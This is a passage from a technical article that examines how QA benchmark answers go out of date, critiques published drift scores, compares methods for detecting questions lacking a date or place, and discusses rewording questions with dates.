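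The same data give a better estimate of BoolQ's drift score. When the answer to a yes-or-no question has flipped, every reply matches either the old answer or the new one. The share of replies wrongly failed plus the share wrongly passed should therefore equal the drift score for any model. For the eight models, that sum is between 26 and 30 per cent. The published drift score of 63.78 matches Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy against current answers on BoolQ to two decimal places, and the published drift score for Natural Questions, 24.19, equals the same model's accuracy on that benchmark. Someone probably copied both numbers from the wrong table.

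On Natural Questions a reply may match neither answer, so the sum is only a minimum. For GPT-4o mini that minimum is 35 per cent, compared with the published 24. With these two corrections, the five drift scores lie between roughly 26 and 37 per cent, unless the true figure for Natural Questions is above that range. There is then little sign that a benchmark's release date predicts how outdated it is. SelfAware, the newest, has a fairly low score, but many of its questions come from older datasets.

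The current answers also contain errors. Human reviewers judged 89.52 per cent of a sample of 105 to be accurate. If a search returns a wrong answer to a question whose real answer hasn't changed, the question looks outdated. If all such errors had this effect, correcting for them would lower TriviaQA's drift score from 37 to about 30 per cent and SelfAware's from 28 to about 20. But errors could also hide real changes, because the model was told to accept search information that was not the most recent if it gave a reasonable answer.

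Two of the eight models also helped to produce the current answers. According to the researchers' replies to peer reviewers, GPT-4o mini extracted answers from Wikipedia and Qwen2.5 14B extracted them from other websites. If either model filled gaps in the evidence from memory, its later replies would match the answers it had extracted. These two models have some of the highest misleading rates, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to newer models being trained on more recent facts. But Llama 3.1 8B came out in the same month as GPT-4o mini and has much lower rates.

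Seven of the eight models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and none used search or extended reasoning. A larger model with a later cutoff would probably give more current answers and so lose more points when scored against an old answer key. Qwen models of different sizes showed a tendency in this direction, but the study gives no figure for the leading models of 2026.

### From a subset to a whole benchmark

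All these percentages refer to time-sensitive questions. To find the effect on a published score, one has to multiply by the share of such questions in the benchmark, and Jiang and colleagues give a formula for this:

adjusted accuracy = original accuracy + Temporal Alignment Gap × (time-sensitive questions ÷ all questions)

GPT-4o mini has the highest misleading rate in the study, 24.06 per cent on Natural Questions. This amounts to 192 of the 798 time-sensitive questions, or 2.5 per cent of all 7,830. But the model also got credit for about 88 outdated answers, so its net loss is 104 questions, which lowers its score on the whole benchmark by 1.3 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B loses almost nothing, so the old key understates the difference between the two models' scores by about 1.3 percentage points. The study also includes a version of the formula that uses the misleading rate instead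 of the gap. This version overcorrects, because it restores the credit a model wrongly lost without subtracting the credit it wrongly gained.

One of the paper's peer reviewers made a similar calculation, multiplying each drift score by the share of time-sensitive questions. This put outdated answers at 0.82 per cent of TriviaQA, 2.46 per cent of Natural Questions, 3.15 per cent of SelfAware, 7.22 per cent of TruthfulQA and 8.77 per cent of BoolQ. Jiang and colleagues objected that this underestimates the bias. The reviewer was right on the arithmetic, because drift can make a verdict wrong only if the gold answer has drifted. The product is therefore the maximum share of verdicts that drift can affect. With the corrected drift scores, this maximum falls to about 4 per cent for BoolQ and rises to at least 3.6 per cent for Natural Questions.

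Effects of this size hardly matter when one model leads another by 20 points, but they do in a close comparison, especially when the models have different training cutoffs or only one of them has search.

### Old passages in BoolQ

BoolQ normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, but the results above come from tests without the passages. When Jiang and colleagues added them, seven of the eight models moved towards the old answers, while the eighth, Llama 2 7B, barely changed. The alignment gap went from +4.9 to −15.8 points for Ministral 8B, from +4.4 to −14.9 for GPT-4o mini and from +2.7 to −12.2 for Qwen2.5 7B.

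The researchers' conclusion that outdated passages make the problem worse holds if the aim is to test knowledge of the present. But BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing what the test requires. The passage supplies the missing date, at least approximately, and the gold answer remains correct relative to it. Removing the passage leaves the question without a date, much as discarding the Wikipedia pages did in NQ-Open.

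Jiang and colleagues' example of an outdated passage also shows how hard it is to tell drift from an answer that was doubtful from the start. The question is whether people have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British television streaming service, and the gold answer is yes. They point out that viewers can now watch free with advertisements or pay to avoid them. But the old passage describes a paid version, ITV Hub+, that removed advertisements, which implies that a free version with advertisements already existed. The drift score cannot exclude such cases because it compares the gold answer only with today's answer, not with the answer that was correct when the annotator wrote it.

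### Earlier evidence from 2020 and 2021

Concern about grading against a fixed key predates current models. In the EfficientQA competition of 2020, a program first compared replies with up to five gold answers per question. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues then had three people re-grade the leading systems' replies as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. The organisers told the raters to imagine that a question whose answer had changed might have been asked at any time since the web began, and to choose "possibly correct" if the reply might have been right at the time.

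The scores rose sharply. Microsoft's system went from 54.0 per cent to 65.8 when only definitely correct replies counted, and to 78.1 when possibly correct ones did too. Changing facts explain only part of the rise. The organisers examined 50 questions where raters had called a reply possibly correct although it did not match the key. In nine of them (18 per cent), the answer depended on the date. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 31 per cent. In 22 per cent of the 50, the reply gave the key's answer in different words. Among replies that raters had called definitely correct, that share was 60 per cent.

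Re-grading also changed some close results. Microsoft led Facebook's best system by 0.1 points in the automatic scores but trailed it by 1.6 in the human ones. The organisers report that the ranking by human scores stayed the same when they kept only unambiguous questions, though their figures show the second and third systems swapping places. A nearly unchanged ranking is consistent with the argument about systematic error. Most systems built for these questions used the same December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so an outdated gold answer would have affected them in much the same way. Models with cutoffs years apart share no such date, so an outdated answer could affect them differently.

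Zhang and Choi graded old systems against an answer key current as of February 2021. They separated 267 questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018 from 209 whose answers had changed.

| System | Source of knowledge | Stable answers | Updated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia | December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| With Wikipedia | February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| With Wikipedia, further trained on newer answers | February 2021 | 28.1% | 17.2% |
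| From memory | Up to February 2019 | 28.8% | 5.3% |
| From memory, further trained on newer answers | Up to February 2019 | 28.1% | 6.7% |

Replacing the old copy of Wikipedia with a new one raised accuracy on updated answers by only 4.3 points, leaving it 15 points below accuracy on stable ones. Part of this gap may exist because questions about changing facts are harder, not because the system's knowledge is outdated. But training on newer answers raised accuracy further, which suggests that the system had learned old answers, or a habit of choosing them, from its original training questions. The model in *Atlas* adapted much better to a newer Wikipedia. The assumed date of a system with search can therefore lie anywhere between the date of its training data and the day of the test, and its builders cannot infer it from the date of the source alone.

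## Finding the questions that lack a date or place

Researchers have used people, trained classifiers, prompted models and outside records to find unanchored questions. A method's recall is the share of unanchored questions that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged questions that are unanchored. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound questions that it flags. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

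Almost all of these methods test whether an answer varies with time or place, but not whether the benchmark stores a date or country with the question, so someone has to check that separately.

### Human labels and written rules

Zhang and Choi used a three-person vote ("yes", "maybe" or "no") for both time and place. They discarded the 11 per cent of questions without two matching votes of "yes" or "no", such as one about the measurements of a vintage oil can. The crowdworkers' agreement score was lower for place (0.56) than for time (0.62). For time, it ranged from 0.45 on MS MARCO, which has many vague queries, to 0.68 on Natural Questions items with answers in tables. Someone auditing a benchmark cannot discard the doubtful cases, so their labels would probably be less consistent than those kept in SituatedQA.

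The researchers also had new crowdworkers label 50 test questions of each type. The published percentages imply that the new group found all 15 time-dependent questions and wrongly flagged three others, labelling 94 per cent correctly. They missed two place-dependent questions and wrongly flagged six others, labelling 84 per cent correctly.

Written rules can make such judgements more uniform. *KNVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives annotators a short set of rules for screening questions about images. A question counts as changing if it is "clearly time-sensitive", contains words such as "this year", "next time" or "last time", or has an answer that changes over decades, such as the top scorer in World Cup history. A question whose answer stays the same for decades, such as the tallest mountain, counts as fixed. Annotators skip any question they mark as changing.

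The first of these rules is circular, and the keyword rule misses hidden dependence, as any list of signal words does. The keyword rule would also wrongly flag a question about the last time the four Beatles performed in public, although the answer, January 1969, will not change. The rule about decades conflicts with other guidelines. Gerd Müller's record of 14 World Cup goals stood from 1974 to 2006. Cheng and colleagues would class the question of who holds the record as changing throughout that period, but an annotator in 2005 who followed the 20-to-30-year rule of Pletenev and colleagues could have called it evergreen. None of the KNVQA rules concerns place.

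### Trained classifiers

With enough labelled questions, researchers can train a small model to predict the annotators' labels. Zhang and Choi used BERT, a 2018 language model that converts a sentence into numbers that a classifier can use. They trained one version on 4,438 questions labelled for time and another on 1,149 labelled for place. Each version receives only the question's wording and returns "dependent" or "not dependent".

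On test data, the larger BERT model correctly judged whether a question's answer depends on time in 93.8 per cent of cases, and whether it depends on place in 80.7 per cent. A classifier that always answered "not dependent" would have scored about 72 and 63 per cent. Recall was similar for time and place (86 and 85 per cent), but precision was 91 per cent for time and only 70 per cent for place. These figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the questions that do not depend on time and 21 per cent of those that do not depend on place.

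The researchers consider these results level with human performance. The comparison is imprecise, because with only 50 questions the crowdworkers' true accuracy on time could be anywhere from about 84 to 98 per cent. The place classifier was trained and tested on questions from which a program had deleted a place name, so it may do worse on questions whose writers never thought of a place.

Pletenev and colleagues trained a newer classifier, EG-E5, which sorts questions in seven languages into evergreen and mutable. Linguists first labelled and answered about 3,300 questions that people had put to a chat assistant. Most were mutable, so the team had GPT-4.1 write another 1,449 to add evergreen examples, and linguists checked those too. The team used 3,487 questions for training and 1,270 for testing.

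Their measure, weighted F1, is the average of the F1 scores for evergreen and mutable questions, weighted by the size of each class. EG-E5 scored 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the general models, and 0.807 for GPT-4.1. The general models were given only ten labelled examples each, whereas EG-E5 had learned the linguists' conventions from thousands. On translated questions from FreshQA, which a different team had labelled, EG-E5 scored 0.848. An auditor can probably expect a score closer to that, though even 0.848 may be slightly high because the researchers used the FreshQA questions for validation during development.

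Weighted F1 does not show the false-alarm rate. Random guessing scores 0.637 on the test set, which suggests that about three quarters of the questions belong to one class. The researchers also found that EG-E5 mistakenly flags evergreen questions twice as often as it misses mutable ones. The false-alarm rate is roughly 8 per cent if most of the questions are evergreen, or roughly 25 per cent if most are mutable.

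### Prompted models

A general language model can identify time-sensitive questions from a definition, without training data. Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5 14B to count a question as time-sensitive if it has a verifiable factual answer that can change, for instance through events, new leaders or scientific progress. In each of three votes, the model writes out its reasoning before answering "yes" or "no".

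The researchers compared the majority verdicts with human labels on 150 questions and reported 100 per cent recall, 90 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.909. Given these figures, 75 of the questions must have been time-sensitive. The model found them all but also flagged 15 of the other 75, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, which is twice the overall error rate. The researchers also appear to have chosen the number of votes and the randomness setting by their results on these same questions, which would somewhat inflate the figures.

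On the benchmarks themselves, however, the false-alarm rate must be below 20 per cent. The prompt flagged only 10.2 per cent of Natural Questions and 2.2 per cent of TriviaQA, and a detector that does better than chance cannot have a false-alarm rate higher than the share of all questions it flags. The 150 questions probably included unusually many borderline cases. An auditor therefore needs to measure a detector's error rates again on each benchmark.

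The prompt excludes questions that depend on local context, so it could miss the voting-age question. Finding questions that lack a place requires a separate prompt.

Repeating a prompt shows roughly how uncertain a label is. Piryani and colleagues ran theirs 13 times per question for RecencyQA. An auditor could accept questions labelled "never" all 13 times and send those with labels that vary to a person. But all 13 replies come from the same model, so if it wrongly treats a record as unbreakable, it may give the same wrong label every time.

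The students who agreed with RecencyQA's labels in 76 per cent of cases were also helped by a short text beside each question, which the model had written to suggest a particular label. When six models labelled the questions without such a text, the best, Gemma 3 27B, matched the dataset in 52 per cent of cases, or 79 per cent if labels one class away counted as matches. Exact estimates of when an answer will change are therefore too unreliable to use without review.

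A model's uncertainty about its own answer is a weak sign that the answer changes over time. Pletenev and colleagues measured this uncertainty in eleven models on 400 questions and found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 with the evergreen labels, which mark whether a question's answer stays the same over time. GPT-4o's choice of whether to search the web was more informative, with a correlation of at least 0.66.

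### Substituting different years

Instead of asking whether an answer can change, an auditor can put different years into the question and compare the answers. Piryani and colleagues tested this on TempAmbiQA, a collection of 8,162 questions from three older datasets. They had labelled 3,879 of them by hand as temporally ambiguous. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a range of years. For questions based on New York Times articles, the researchers used 1987 to 2007, the period of the articles. For the rest they used 2000 to 2024.
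2. Add the first year to the question, for example "who has the oldest team in the nba as of 2000?"
3. Make a second version with another year from the range.
4. Ask a model whether the two versions have the same answer.
5. If the model replies "no", label the question ambiguous and stop. If it replies "yes", return to step 3 with a new year. If no years are left, label the question unambiguous.

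In the basketball example, the model's answer was "yes" for every year up to 2021 and "no" for 2022. Trying every year finds the change after 22 comparisons, and trying every second year finds it after 11. Steps of five or ten years need fewer comparisons but would miss this change, because the last year they reach is 2020. Stable questions need the most comparisons, since the search has to run to the end of the range. For a benchmark with 900 stable questions, trying every year from 2001 to 2024 takes 21,600 comparisons for those questions alone.

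Comparing only the first and last years would miss answers that change and then change back, as the name of Kazakhstan's capital did between 2000 and 2024, though it would take the least work. A fixed range of years also misses answers that change only before or after it.

The method performed poorly. With Qwen 110B and every second year, it had a recall of 86 per cent and a precision of 59 per cent, for an F1 of 0.699. Flagging every question in the dataset would have given an F1 of 0.644. These figures imply that the method wrongly flagged 55 per cent of the stable questions.

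Trying fewer years helps only a little. With one randomly chosen year, the same model still wrongly flagged about 38 per cent of the stable questions, compared with 57 per cent when it tried all the years. If each comparison had an independent 38 per cent chance of error, trying all the years would flag nearly all of the stable questions. The model must therefore make errors repeatedly on some questions and hardly ever on others, which extra comparisons cannot correct.

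One weakness is that the prompt asks only whether the two answers are the same, so the model never states them and a reviewer cannot check them. Some of the human labels are also doubtful. The team's prompts include "What is Jalal Talabani the leader of?" as a labelled example of an unambiguous question, although he led a Kurdish party for decades and was also president of Iraq from 2005 to 2014.

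Piryani and colleagues conclude that substitution works better than asking a model directly. GPT-4, for instance, labeled almost every question ambiguous when asked directly. But the direct prompt asked whether the question was "ambiguous" without mentioning time, so a better prompt might have worked as well as substitution. On the questions taken from SituatedQA, the best substitution run reached an F1 of 0.695, while Zhang and Choi's larger BERT model had reached 0.885 on SituatedQA's own test labels.

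Substitution can also show whether a question needs to name a place. An auditor could add "in Austria" and then "in India" to the question about the voting age and get two different answers. Comparing India with Germany would miss the problem, because the voting age is 18 in both.

### Records and conflicting sources

Outside records can show that an answer has changed, which avoids relying on a model's memory. Wikidata, the database of linked facts that accompanies Wikipedia, lets editors attach start and end dates to a fact. If it lists successive Attorneys General with their dates, a program can find when the answer changed and which period fits the gold answer. The program first has to match the question to the right entry and relation, which is difficult when the question is loosely worded. A missing end date may mean either that the fact still holds or that nobody has updated the entry.

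Using Wikidata to sort whole types of fact into fixed and changing is riskier. Pletenev and colleagues tested a classifier based on MuLan, a dataset that sorts facts this way. The classifier scored a weighted F1 of 0.340, far below random guessing. They blame unrealistic assumptions in the data, such as treating a city's sister cities as permanent.

Edit counts are a cruder sign that a fact changes over time. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) counted how often editors changed the Wikidata entry for a given subject and relation. They labelled facts with more than one edit as temporal and took their static facts from those with none. But an edit may only correct a mistake, and a fact about an obscure person can change without anyone editing the entry. To find disputed facts, the researchers used pairs of Wikipedia edits in which one editor reversed another's change. They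 tried to filter out vandalism and rewording, then had people check the resulting questions.

Conflicts between sources can reveal a missing date even when no database covers the fact. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) used such conflicts in *SimpleQA Verified* to clean up SimpleQA, whose writers had already tried to avoid answers that change. They compared each gold answer with the web pages the original annotators had cited and with answers from several models that could search. For non-numerical answers, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources disagreed, and corrected the key where they could, which reduced the set from 1,218 questions to 1,117. For numerical answers, a model with a calculator-like program checked whether the sources were within 5 per cent of the gold answer, and 1,073 questions remained.

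The two steps removed 12 per cent of the questions, but Haas and colleagues do not report how many of the conflicts were due to time. The 12 per cent is also a poor estimate for SimpleQA as a whole, because when the researchers thinned out similar questions earlier, they preferred to keep those that three leading models all answered wrongly. A faulty gold answer can cause all three models to be marked wrong.

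A check with a tolerance of 5 per cent misses answers that change slowly. For example, HotpotQA's gold answer for the population of Hong Kong, 7.2 million, is within 3 per cent of the 2025 figure. Agreement between sources is also weak evidence that an answer is stable, because pages written in the same year tend to agree, as do annotators who work in the same month.

Jiang and colleagues measured drift by searching for the current answer to each question. This avoids that problem, but it identifies only benchmark answers that are already out of date. It also takes a lot of searching. They found the answer on Wikipedia for only 22.3 per cent of their time-sensitive questions, and their system ran up to 15 wider web searches for each of the others.

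### Errors that recur

Many mistakes come from a few kinds of question. Pletenev and colleagues sorted EG-E5's errors by type, and the examples below are theirs.

| Kind of question | Mutable, but passed as evergreen | Evergreen, but flagged as mutable |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | The most popular social network | The shortest war in history |
| People and legendary figures | Films in which Simu Liu has acted | The age of Ded Moroz, the Russian Father Frost |
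| Geography and nature | The location of the largest zoo | The area of Liechtenstein |
| Events | The year of the Russian presidential election | The role of the French Revolution |
| Questions that name a recent year | (none listed) | The best actor of 2024 |

Questions with superlatives cause both false positives and false negatives because the same grammar is used for records that can no longer change, current fashions and measurements that scientists may revise. A classifier that sees only the question often lacks the outside knowledge to judge these questions or ones about living people, so it has to guess from the type of question.

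Because of its errors on recent years, an auditor who relied on EG-E5 would waste time on questions that already contain their date. One example is a question about the best actor of 2024. EG-E5 has no information about today's date and sometimes treats 2024 as unfinished.

Some of the listed errors may be faults in the labels. The linguists labelled the number of living elephant species as evergreen, so the researchers count EG-E5's classification of "mutable" as a mistake. But the International Union for Conservation of Nature raised its count from two to three only in 2021, when it began to treat African forest and savanna elephants as separate species. The linguists also labelled the year Vesuvius last erupted as evergreen. The answer has been 1944 for more than 80 years, but it could change because the volcano is still active.

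### Why many flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when most questions are sound. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unanchored. A detector that catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 900 sound questions, or 90, will flag 190 in total. Only about 53 per cent of the flagged questions are unanchored.

In general, if *π* is the share of unanchored questions, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

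precision = *πr* ÷ (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If only 2 per cent of the questions are unanchored, the same detector's precision falls to 17 per cent. The next table applies the error rates calculated above to the benchmark with 100 unanchored questions in 1,000.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Questions flagged | Truly unanchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100% | 10% | 190 | 100 (53%) |
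| BERT for time (Zhang and Choi) | 86% | 3% | 115 | 86 (75%) |
| BERT for place (Zhang and Choi) | 85% | 21% | 278 | 85 (31%) |
| Two-condition prompt, 150-question sample (Jiang and colleagues) | 100% | 20% | 280 | 100 (36%) |
| Substitution, every second year (Piryani and colleagues) | 86% | 55% | 582 | 86 (15%) |

The rows show why nobody should delete flagged questions automatically. With the place classifier, that would remove 193 sound questions along with 85 faulty ones. The rows are not a fair ranking, because the researchers used different questions and labels, and the error rates would change on a new benchmark.

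Running a second detector on the flagged questions helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the worked example, a second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave only nine false alarms. In practice, both detectors are likely to wrongly flag questions about superlatives and living people, so more false alarms would remain.

### An order of checks for an existing benchmark

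An auditor can begin with cheap checks that miss little and save human judgement for the questions that remain.

1. Read the documentation for a collection date, a snapshot or a country. If every question comes with a dated passage, the date is not missing.
2. Search the questions for words such as "current", "last", "next" and "our", and flag the matches. Do not clear a question just because it has none of these words.
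3. Prompt at least two models about time and, separately, about place. Flag a question if any of them says that the answer varies. At this stage a false alarm costs a few minutes of review, but a missed question may stay in the benchmark for years.
4. For each flagged question, collect actual answers for at least two dates or two countries, with a source for each. Use Wikidata's dates where they exist. If the question already names the date and place it needs, clear it.
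5. Have three people judge the flagged questions with this evidence in front of them. For place, choose people from different countries. Zhang and Choi paid 15 cents per labelling task, so three votes on each of 190 questions would have cost them at most about $86.
6. Have the same people check a random sample of the unflagged questions. If they find no unanchored question among 150, the true share is probably below 2 per cent. In the worked example, that could still mean up to 16 missed questions among the 810 that the detector did not flag.
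7. For each confirmed question, record the date or place that makes the gold answer correct. If there is none, the gold answer was wrong from the start, and adding a date or place will not repair it.

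## Writing the date into the question

Once reviewers have confirmed that a question lacks a date, a benchmark builder can reword it so that its gold answer stays correct. The builder can ask about a fact that does not change, tie the question to a completed event or period, or add "as of" and a date. The builder could also leave the wording alone and store the date as separate data, but a question that contains its own date still works after someone copies it into another benchmark.

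### Three versions of one question

The answer to "Who is the CEO of Apple?" has changed several times. Each way of writing a date into the question settles which answer is correct, but tests something different.

| Method | Reworded question | Answer | What a correct reply requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evergreen fact | Who was Apple's first CEO? | Michael Scott | One fact about the company's history |
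| Completed period | Who was the CEO of Apple in 1982? | Mike Markkula | Matching a CEO to a year |
| "As of" a date | Who was the CEO of Apple as of 31 December 2023? | Tim Cook | Knowing who held the post that day |

A model can answer the evergreen version without information about Scott's successors, but it must use the year to answer the second version. *MINED* (2025), a benchmark that pairs questions with images, makes this harder by placing a passage about Scott as CEO in 1979 before a question about who held the post in 1982. A model that ignores the year will probably repeat Scott's name.

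The "as of" version is closest to the original question, but a correct answer to it is weak evidence of recent knowledge. Tim Cook became Apple's CEO in August 2011, so a model trained only on text from 2012 could answer correctly. The question tests recent knowledge only if the answer changed shortly before the stated date.

Benchmark builders who want only evergreen questions still have to decide which ones qualify. *Shared Doubt* (2026) includes a prompt for filtering MKQA, a multilingual question set. The prompt tells a model to flag questions that depend on a current role, ranking, statistic, record or version, and to pass those whose answers depend on history, completed events or released creative works. The last exemption is risky because it explicitly covers television series, which can gain seasons after release, as *American Horror Story* did when it went from 9 to 10.

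### SimpleQA's rules and checks

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. The people hired to write them had to give each question a single answer that would not change. "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy" fails this rule because the medical drama may give her a new partner. Adding "in Season 13" keeps the answer from changing. Another question, about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, specifies the year 2010.

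The rules and checks on time worked as follows:

1. The trainer wrote a question whose answer should not change, and linked to a page that supported the answer.
2. The question had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023.
3. ChatGPT, prompted with a few examples, looked for violations such as changeable answers. The team sent flagged questions back for revision.
4. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer, and also said whether the answer would stay the same over time.
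5. The team removed the question if the two answers disagreed or the second trainer did not consider it timeless.

The fourth step is better than just comparing the two trainers' answers, because the second trainer may name the same officeholder as the first and still notice that the officeholder could change.

Wei and colleagues then had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. They traced 28 mismatches to faults in the benchmark and estimated an error rate of about 3 per cent. The common faults were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that disagreed and questions with more than one correct answer. For example, a question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition had two correct answers, 2014 and 2015. This check is weak evidence about answer drift, since the third trainer probably worked too soon after the others for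 many answers to have changed.

### The dispute over "as of" clauses

Wei and colleagues barred SimpleQA's trainers from adding "as of 2023" to a question because it would make the dataset "somewhat contrived".

That complaint is about style, and "as of 2023" can still fix an answer as firmly as "in Season 13" if the answer did not change that year. People also add context to their own searches. Zhang and Choi estimate that 10 per cent of NQ-Open questions contain a phrase that specifies the context, although this figure also covers context other than dates and wording other than "as of".

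The ban is useful because it stops trainers from attaching the same year to any question whose answer can change, which could fill the benchmark with facts about 2023. They have to find a particular season, ceremony or term of office instead. A bare year is also imprecise, because "as of 2023" could refer to January or December.

But some facts, such as running totals, records and populations, have no natural event that would date them. Adding "as of the end of 2014" to the question about who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA makes Ray Allen the permanent answer, and it is hard to think of a more natural wording that would do the same. The ban therefore makes a benchmark less likely to include such facts.

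The ban does little harm in a new benchmark, where writers can choose other questions, but it is too strict for repairing an old one. An auditor usually wants to keep the gold answer and most of the wording, and adding an "as of" clause with a full date preserves both.

An "as of" clause works best for a continuing state, such as holding an office, and reads badly with a single event. For example, Zhang and Choi's automatic template produced "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?", where "in the 2017 WNBA draft" would have been clearer.

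### How an added date affects replies

Zhang and Choi tested this template in 2021 on two systems, one that retrieved Wikipedia passages and one that answered without retrieving any text. They added dates to questions that needed them and to 400 static questions, whose answers do not change over time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System and wording | Static questions | Date chosen from within the answer's period | Date when the answer became true |
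|---|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia, no date | 44.2 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| With Wikipedia, date added | 28.8 | 15.9 | 18.5 |
| With Wikipedia, date added, further training | 39.8 | 17.2 | 24.9 |
| From memory, no date | 27.2 | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| From memory, date added | 19.5 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| From memory, date added, further training | 26.0 | 16.2 | 18.3 |

Adding an unnecessary date lowered the score of the system with Wikipedia by 15.4 points, more than a third of its correct answers. The system that relied on memory lost 7.7 points. Zhang and Choi write that the loss was especially large for the second system, but their figures show the opposite. Further training on questions with dates recovered most of the loss in both cases, so the systems probably lost many of these points because they had seen few questions worded this way.

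These results are a good reason not to add a date to every question in a benchmark, but they are weaker evidence against adding one where it is needed. Dates helped both systems when they marked the start of the period in which the answer was correct, perhaps because articles often mention the day someone took office. A date from the middle of that period made no difference to the system with Wikipedia and lowered the other system's accuracy by about 3 points.

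More recent models make good use of dates, though not reliably. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) removed the year from 3,000 questions that ended with one. Six models, including GPT-4, then failed on 40 to 49 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly with the year. Replacing the year with a relative date such as "5 years ago" caused almost as large a loss, of 28 to 50 per cent. Moving the year to the front of the question raised the number of correct answers by only 0.6 to 4.8 per cent. A benchmark builder should therefore write an absolute date, but its position in the question matters little.

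Sometimes a model ignores the date. Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and it correctly named Nawaz Sharif. It also named him for 1970, 1995 and 2010, when he was not in office.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tests "as of" wording most directly, comparing "Who is the [role] of [subject]?" with "As of [date], who was the [role] of [subject]?" for 8,746 changes of officeholder. Without a date, four small models favoured the earlier holder in 53 to 54 per cent of cases. The recovery rate of 61 to 81 per cent for dated wording, reported earlier, covers only cases in which the researchers already knew that a date could make the model favour the newer holder, so it does not estimate how often adding a date would correct an outdated reply.

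Two studies from 2026 come close to repeating Zhang and Choi's test of unnecessary dates. Both put the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open models tasks such as school mathematics and programming. In the median case, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed 6.6 per cent of replies from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of these changes cancelled out, so total accuracy moved by only 2.3 percentage points. Processing the questions in smaller batches, with the date unchanged, also changed whether 4.2 per cent of replies were right, so part of the effect may be a general sensitivity to small changes.

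In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with every date in 2024. On multiple-choice questions that do not depend on time, scores on the best and worst dates differed by 2.5 points on average and by 6 at most. These gaps overstate the effect of a typical date because they compare the extremes of a whole year. GPT-5.1's score varied by up to 4 points within one week, and no date was consistently better than the others.

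These effects are much smaller than the 15-point loss of 2021. But both studies compare one date with another, so neither measures the loss from adding a date to a question that had none.

The newest models seem to handle competing dates better. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about a stated day and gave them an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page. One question was about the ice hockey player Jordan Harris's team, which was the Columbus Blue Jackets in the older version and the Boston Bruins in the newer one. Both versions carried the true date of their last edit. The researchers also labelled each version with a collection date, and tested what happened when the older version's collection date matched the day in the question and the newer version's was one day later.

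This lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points compared with the reverse labelling, but had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A date in the question may therefore not be enough for a weaker model with search, because the pages it finds have their own dates.

### Rewriting existing questions

To add a date without changing the gold answer, an auditor first has to find out when that answer was true. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, give a definition that works as a rule for this. If a fact held from date *a* to date *b*, a period *τ* is correct for it only if all of *τ* lies within that time:

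*τ* ⊆ [*a*, *b*]

Harsh Vardhan, the gold answer to the question about India's environment minister, held the post from May 2017 to May 2019. The only full calendar year in that period is 2018, so he is the only correct answer to "Who was India's environment minister in 2018?" With 2017 or 2019, the question would have more than one answer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated the rewriting in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They needed stable questions to test how easily misleading context changes a model's answers. They took questions from SimpleQA, HotpotQA and the science question set SciQ, and had a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, add missing dates, replace vague references with names and make sure each question had one answer. In their example, "Who is the CEO?" becomes "Who was the CEO of [Company] in 2015?" They kept a question only if the model stated a confidence above 0.7 that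 the original gold answer was still valid.

Adding a year to the question only helps if the year is right. If the person in the answer key became CEO in 2016, adding "in 2015" makes a once-correct answer permanently wrong. The model can be confident about the wrong date, so checking the period against Wikidata or a dated web page would be safer.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* relies mainly on deletion. It left 321 changeable questions out of its dataset, QuireQA, and flagged 28 more stable ones for a later check. Adding a date could probably have saved many of the 321, but someone would have had to research the right period for each.

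The researchers also rewrote 13 questions that used the future tense for events that had since happened. For instance, "Who will host the 2018 World Cup?" could become "Who hosted the 2018 World Cup?" Changing the tense is enough only if the question already identifies the event. A question about the next Winter Olympics would also need the year.

The team corrected 73 wrong or outdated answers among the 1,679 questions it kept, about 4 per cent. Reviewers therefore need to check the gold answer even when the question looks stable.

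### Where dated questions still fail

A year is too imprecise if the answer changed during it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues call such a year transitional. Their example is the American head of government in 1865, when Andrew Johnson took over from Abraham Lincoln in April, so either name is defensible. If an office changes hands every four years, about one calendar year in four is transitional. If answers last only a year, nearly every calendar year is transitional, unless the question is about an annual event such as a sports draft.

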